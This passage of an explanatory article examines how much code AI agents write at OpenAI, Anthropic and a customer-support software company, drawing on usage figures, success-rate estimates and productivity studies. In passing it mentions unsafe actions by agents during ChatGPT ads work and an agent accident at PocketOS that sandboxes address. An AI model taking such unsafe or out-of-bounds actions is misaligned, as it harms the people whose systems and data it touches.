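Sottiaux, the head of Codex, gave a similar account of review that month on the podcast *The Pragmatic Engineer*. According to *Codex主管Tibo*, 龙's Chinese report on the appearance, he said that every pull request at OpenAI must pass an automatic security scan before it can be merged. This is stricter than the harness team's process in February, at least for security. He also called the company's models "superhuman" at review and said they find logic errors that would take a person hours to track down, but the report gives no figures to support this.

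Sottiaux thinks people should focus on what a change is for and whether it is worth making. He said review had always been partly a way for colleagues to share information and agree on a direction, ideally before anyone wrote the code. Once they agree on what a component must do and which conditions it must always meet, he cares much less about what happens inside it. Such a discussion would have helped at the web shop, where the costly mistake was about what the team wanted. But when agents do the reviewing, the discussion no longer happens automatically, so someone has to arrange it. At OpenAI, he said, 100 agents sometimes contribute to the same project over one weekend, which leaves very little time to settle a disagreement about its purpose.

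### How the ChatGPT ads team checked its code

The most recent account of practice at OpenAI is Brian Yang's November 17 talk about using Codex to build ChatGPT's advertising product. QCon San Francisco's *Brian Yang* describes him as an engineer on the ads team who previously worked on search at OpenAI and held earlier jobs at Google, Meta and LinkedIn.

According to the abstract of his talk, "Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI," the team used Codex from the first day and brought the product to more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under six weeks (QCon San Francisco, 2026). The title sounds as if six weeks was the time taken to write the product, but the abstract gives it as the time taken to reach that revenue. Annual recurring revenue is the current rate of income extended over a year, so $100 million is about $8.3 million a month. The figure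 shows that advertisers were paying for a working product, but it is weak evidence of the code's quality, since ChatGPT's enormous audience would attract advertisers in any case.

Yang divides the work much as Brockman does. Agents carry out tasks, check the results and try again. People are responsible for the intent, the architecture, the constraints and the decision to release. He doesn't list reading all of the code among their duties.

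According to InfoQ, he described layered testing, sandboxes and batched reviews of pull requests. In layered testing, a change typically goes through quick checks of small pieces, then slower tests of how the pieces work together, and perhaps a release to a few users before everyone gets it. An agent can repeat the quick checks many times an hour, and the slower tests catch some of the errors those checks miss. Sandboxes address accidents like the one at PocketOS.

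Reviewing code in batches interrupts engineers less often. Suppose an engineer gets eight pull requests a day, needs five minutes for each and loses another ten minutes of concentration after every interruption. Reviewing them one at a time takes two hours, while reviewing them in two sittings takes one. But finished changes have to wait, which the harness team wanted to avoid. People on Yang's team presumably did at least some of these reviews, since an agent gains little from batching. The greater caution would make sense, because his product was public and handled advertisers' money.

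His main example was reducing latency, the time a system takes to respond to a request. The team measures the current speed and looks for the slow steps. Agents then try out improvements, testing both the speed and whether the system still works correctly, until the tests confirm an improvement. This suits agents well because the result of every attempt can be measured.

There is no such number for slop, which InfoQ reports was one of the problems Yang described, along with unsafe actions by agents. A change can make the system faster, pass every test and still leave the code harder to maintain. The available accounts of the talk don't cover how often either problem occurred, how much of the code people read, or who was accountable when a change went wrong.

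Yang also disagreed that teams should use as many tokens as they can, which Lopopolo had come close to recommending. He advised using more only when tests show that it leads to faster or more reliable work that the team accepts. Brockman described the opposite pressure in his interview with Stratechery, saying that software engineers were working harder than ever because any time their agents were idle was time they would never get back.

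## What has been measured since May 2026

When Brockman gave his percentages in April, people outside OpenAI had little data to check them against. In June the company began publishing detailed figures on how its staff use agents. Outside researchers have since studied the output of Anthropic's staff, the engineers who build Codex, and the developers at a business software company.

### How much people use agents

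In their June study, Johnston and colleagues compare how many output tokens people generate with Codex and with ChatGPT. OpenAI's summary of the study reports that Codex accounted for 99.8% of the company's weekly output tokens. For the average employee, the share was a little over 85%.

The difference comes from heavy users. Suppose one employee generates a million tokens a week, all with Codex, and another generates 1,000 with Codex and 1,000 with ChatGPT. Codex's share averages 75% across the two employees, but Codex accounts for 99.9% of their combined tokens.

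Outside OpenAI, Codex accounted for 63% of output tokens at organizations and 16.5% among individual users, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). About 17% of active users at those organizations used Codex, up from almost none in August 2025. If the 63% and 17% figures cover the same period, the average Codex user there generated about ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average user did with ChatGPT.

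Use has grown in every kind of job at OpenAI. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median active user's output tokens rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. Engineering and coding made up only a little over a quarter of what business staff did with Codex, so the 99.8% figure doesn't measure the share of code that agents write.

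People also gave agents longer tasks. OpenAI had a language model read the Codex transcripts of a random 0.1% of individual users and estimate how long each request would have taken a person. By May 2026, 80.6% of the sampled users had made at least one request estimated at more than 30 minutes of human work, 70.2% had made one estimated at more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one estimated at more than eight hours. A single request puts a user in the last group, so the share of all requests that were that long may be much lower than 25.6%. The estimates also count requests whether or not the agent completed them.

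Token counts have the same limitation. An agent that corrects the web shop's delivery rule on the first attempt might generate 5,000 tokens. If it misunderstands the problem and rewrites the page three times before the developer gives up, it might generate 100,000 and leave nothing to merge.

Use of coding agents has grown fastest among OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, values their use at the prices outside customers pay. In January the median researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. In October the figures were $2,400 and $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

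A fourfold rise in about two months is a doubling roughly every month. Emberson found the same pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI warned that some of the increase may come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

Agents' running time doesn't depend on prices. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The October average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Each researcher therefore had about 46 hours of agent time a day, which is possible only because several agents run at once.

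OpenAI also surveyed 101 people on how much they valued the agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical, so the answer is better evidence of enthusiasm than of productivity.

### The latest shares of code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most carefully defined recent share. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. This figure counts lines merged into production code, whereas the 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders have mentioned also includes scripts and experiments.

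The true share is probably well above 80%. Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically. The company's figures for total output also suggest a higher share. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining fifth would be 1.6 times the typical engineer's entire daily output in 2024. People would be writing less code by hand than before only if the code not written by Claude made up less than an eighth of the total.

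OpenAI's September report says that researchers were contributing code faster but gives no AI share of code.

An ordinary software company has reached a similar level. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for businesses. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that the company attributed to AI rose from almost zero to about 90%.

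The company was a favorable setting for agents because it had encouraged its developers to experiment with AI and put no limit on their use of it. The researchers couldn't observe how the company attached the labels, and a label covers a whole pull request even if a person rewrote half of it.

### The evidence for a jump in December 2025

Their data come closer than anything else to a monthly record of the change Brockman described, and they come from a company that doesn't sell a coding agent. The labeled share rose fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, which fits his date well. But the company was also rolling out its AI tools at the time, and its developers took up each new model gradually, so the new model may not have been the only cause of the rise.

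The OpenAI data are harder to explain by a change in a single month. The average engineer had moved most of their usage to Codex by December, but the median engineer's token use rose 27-fold between November and June. If it had quadrupled in December, it would still have risen almost sevenfold by June. Willison (2026), commenting on the September report, wrote that 2026 was the year when agentic engineering "really took off at OpenAI."

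Two other series measure how much work engineers delivered. Epoch AI examined the public Codex repository, focusing on 41 core contributors. It had three language models read each merged pull request and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce it without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, spread the hours over the days the contributor had worked on the change, and counted the days on which someone delivered an unusual amount.

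The other series is Anthropic's code output per person, relative to 2021–2024. The quarterly figures come from Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models.

| Quarter | Codex contributors' days with 12 or more hours' worth of work | Days with 24 or more hours' worth | Code per person at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, second (partial) | 14.9% | 2.0% | – |
| 2025, third | 7.1% | 0.7% | – |
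| 2025, fourth | 7.3% | 1.0% | 2.5 times |
| 2026, first | 18.0% | 5.1% | 5.8 times |
| 2026, second (partial for Codex) | 25.1% | 8.2% | 8 times |

Among the Codex contributors, the share of days with 12 or more hours' worth of work barely changed in the last quarter of 2025, then more than doubled to 18% in the next quarter. Epoch AI found a share of 7.3% for the last quarter of 2025, with a margin of error that reaches only to 9.2%. If the share had been 7% in October and November and 18% in December, the figure for the quarter would have been about 11%. The rise in output therefore probably came mostly after the new year, although people work fewer days in December, which would make a jump that month harder to see.

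The share of code written by agents could still have jumped in December, because that share can rise without any increase in output. The extra output could have come in January, as people learned to run several agents at once.

The hour estimates are rough. On the typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The comparison between quarters is more reliable than the absolute number of hours, since the same models evaluated all the pull requests.

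### How much agents finish alone

OpenAI's November report on its researchers, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents complete tasks without human intervention, which usage figures don't show. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

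These are estimates because nobody checks the outcome of every session by hand. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify sessions by whether the task succeeded, and grouped them by how long the task would have taken a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may have made the agents look better than they were, since agents can check their own work on tasks with clear outcomes. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures don't form a single series.

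OpenAI's estimates for six-hour tasks are 35% for October and 13% for March. If a six-hour task were simply two three-hour tasks in a row, the three-hour figures of 46% and 23% would give only 21% and 5%. Either agents recover from some of their mistakes on long tasks, or researchers delegate a long task only when it suits an agent.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and serving means delivering those answers to users. An agent watching a training run can compare the latest measurements with what it expects and report anything odd. Inference code has to be correct and very fast on expensive chips, much like the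 work of the systems engineer Brockman described as a late convert.

OpenAI's 25% figure for complex inference coding tasks counts only successes without human intervention, so the other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, misreads the figure as meaning that agents failed 75% of the tasks.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October, which could greatly affect the overall success rate. Suppose they delegated only monitoring and inference code, with the success rates above. Agents would succeed on 36% of tasks if monitoring made up a fifth of them, and on 57% if it made up three fifths, with no improvement in the model. The September report listed monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January, so a shift in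 tasks may explain some of the improvement. But researchers who trust agents more also give them harder tasks, which lowers the success rate.

Agents can write nearly all of the code even if their success rate is 46%. Suppose researchers give agents 100 coding tasks of about three hours each. The agents finish 46 alone and another 44 after a person corrects them, and people do the last ten by hand. If every task needs the same amount of code, the agents write 90% of it. Only the 46% figure comes from OpenAI, and the other numbers are hypothetical. But OpenAI's September report supports the assumption that agents often succeed with human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

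Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. By comparison, Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May.

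The measurement most similar to Brockman's two percentages also comes from Anthropic. Anthropic reports that on the most open-ended problems its staff brought to Claude Code, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That implies a rate of about 26% in November 2025. A session counts as a success if Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

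This is nearly a rise from 20% to 80%, but it took six months, covers one company's hardest category of tasks, and relies on Claude to grade Claude's work. Brockman told Kantrowitz that agents could already do 80% of "your tasks" in December. OpenAI's 23% in March is compatible with that if he meant shorter tasks or tasks with a person steering, but makes it harder to believe if he meant long research tasks done without help.

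### What came of the extra code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company studied by He and colleagues called for doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, and each developer was opening roughly 40 a month with the label and four or five without it. Agents had therefore taken over about four fifths of the work that people used to do by hand, and had added as much again.

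To estimate how much of the doubling AI had caused, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. They then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same during those months. If a developer went from 20 pull requests to 28 (a 40% rise) while those colleagues went from 20 to 22 (a 10% rise), the estimated effect of AI would be 30 percentage points.

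The main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive, measured in pull requests, at the level of use they had reached by April. Starting to use AI brought an immediate gain of about 12%, and the rest came as developers used it more. The effect could be larger, up to double the productivity, because the method can't detect a benefit that reached everyone in the same month. It could also be smaller, because two stricter methods put the average gain from adopting AI at about 14% and 18%, though neither result was statistically conclusive.

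The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Heavy use may not be the cause, because very productive developers may have more use for agents. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. The gain in older repositories was 12%, which could have been due to chance. The smaller gain in older repositories fits Lopopolo's warning that his team's results would not carry over to an existing codebase.

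The study's most surprising result is that developers who used AI did not pull further ahead of those who didn't after the release of Opus 4.5. A sudden improvement in agents should have widened the gap. But the test is weak because few developers were still working without AI, and even they could benefit from better automatic reviews.

The developers don't seem to have inflated their number of pull requests, though this is easy to do, for example by splitting one change into three. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

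The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is reassuring about obvious failures, but it is a poor measure of slop, which may work for a year before it causes trouble. People also checked changes less closely. They reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage.

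The load on each reviewer doubled, even though reviews were less thorough. Pull requests with the AI label took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than similar ones without it.

The extra output was also cheap by OpenAI's standards. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, but the median OpenAI researcher used nearly three times that much in a day in October.

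Anthropic's eightfold increase counts lines of code, which measure finished work even less directly than pull requests do. Anthropic warns that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower than that.

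Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's whole output. He used a standard formula from economics, in which output depends on both code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and writing. Let *M* be the increase in code, β the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and *U* the increase in total output. If AI helps only with code, then

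*U* = *M*^β.

With an eightfold increase in code and half the time spent on coding, total output rises by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa also varied how easily it does so, and over a wide range the answer stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. If code can't replace other work, researchers have a reason to spend less time coding, so only an enormous speedup could have produced eight times the code. That speedup would have freed a lot of time for everything else. If code replaces other work easily, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup can explain the same increase.

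These estimates treat a new line of code as equal in value to an old one, which may be wrong. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer by a factor near the middle of that range, the eightfold increase shrinks to a factor of 4.4, and Kwa's estimate falls to about two. Some of the code may also have little value. Kwa mentions a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody at METR would have written by hand.

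Other code that nobody would have written by hand is clearly valuable. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one type of error by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. A line count doesn't measure the difference in value between these fixes and the diagram.

Kwa's best guess is that agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. The company's research as a whole would speed up by less, because experiments also need computing power. He cites a rough estimate that making researchers 2.83 times as productive would make research overall 1.77 times as fast.

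Experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI could settle some of this, but the earlier ones disagree. He and colleagues cite trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, and METR's trial, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer. The developers in METR's trial believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%, which is a good reason to distrust surveys. That trial used tools from early 2025, which predate the models Brockman was talking about. According to Kwa, METR could not run a new randomized trial because developers now want to use AI so much.

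METR has instead looked at Anthropic's models themselves. In an assessment published on November 5, it estimated that the models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, The Rundown AI reports. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. But it had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.
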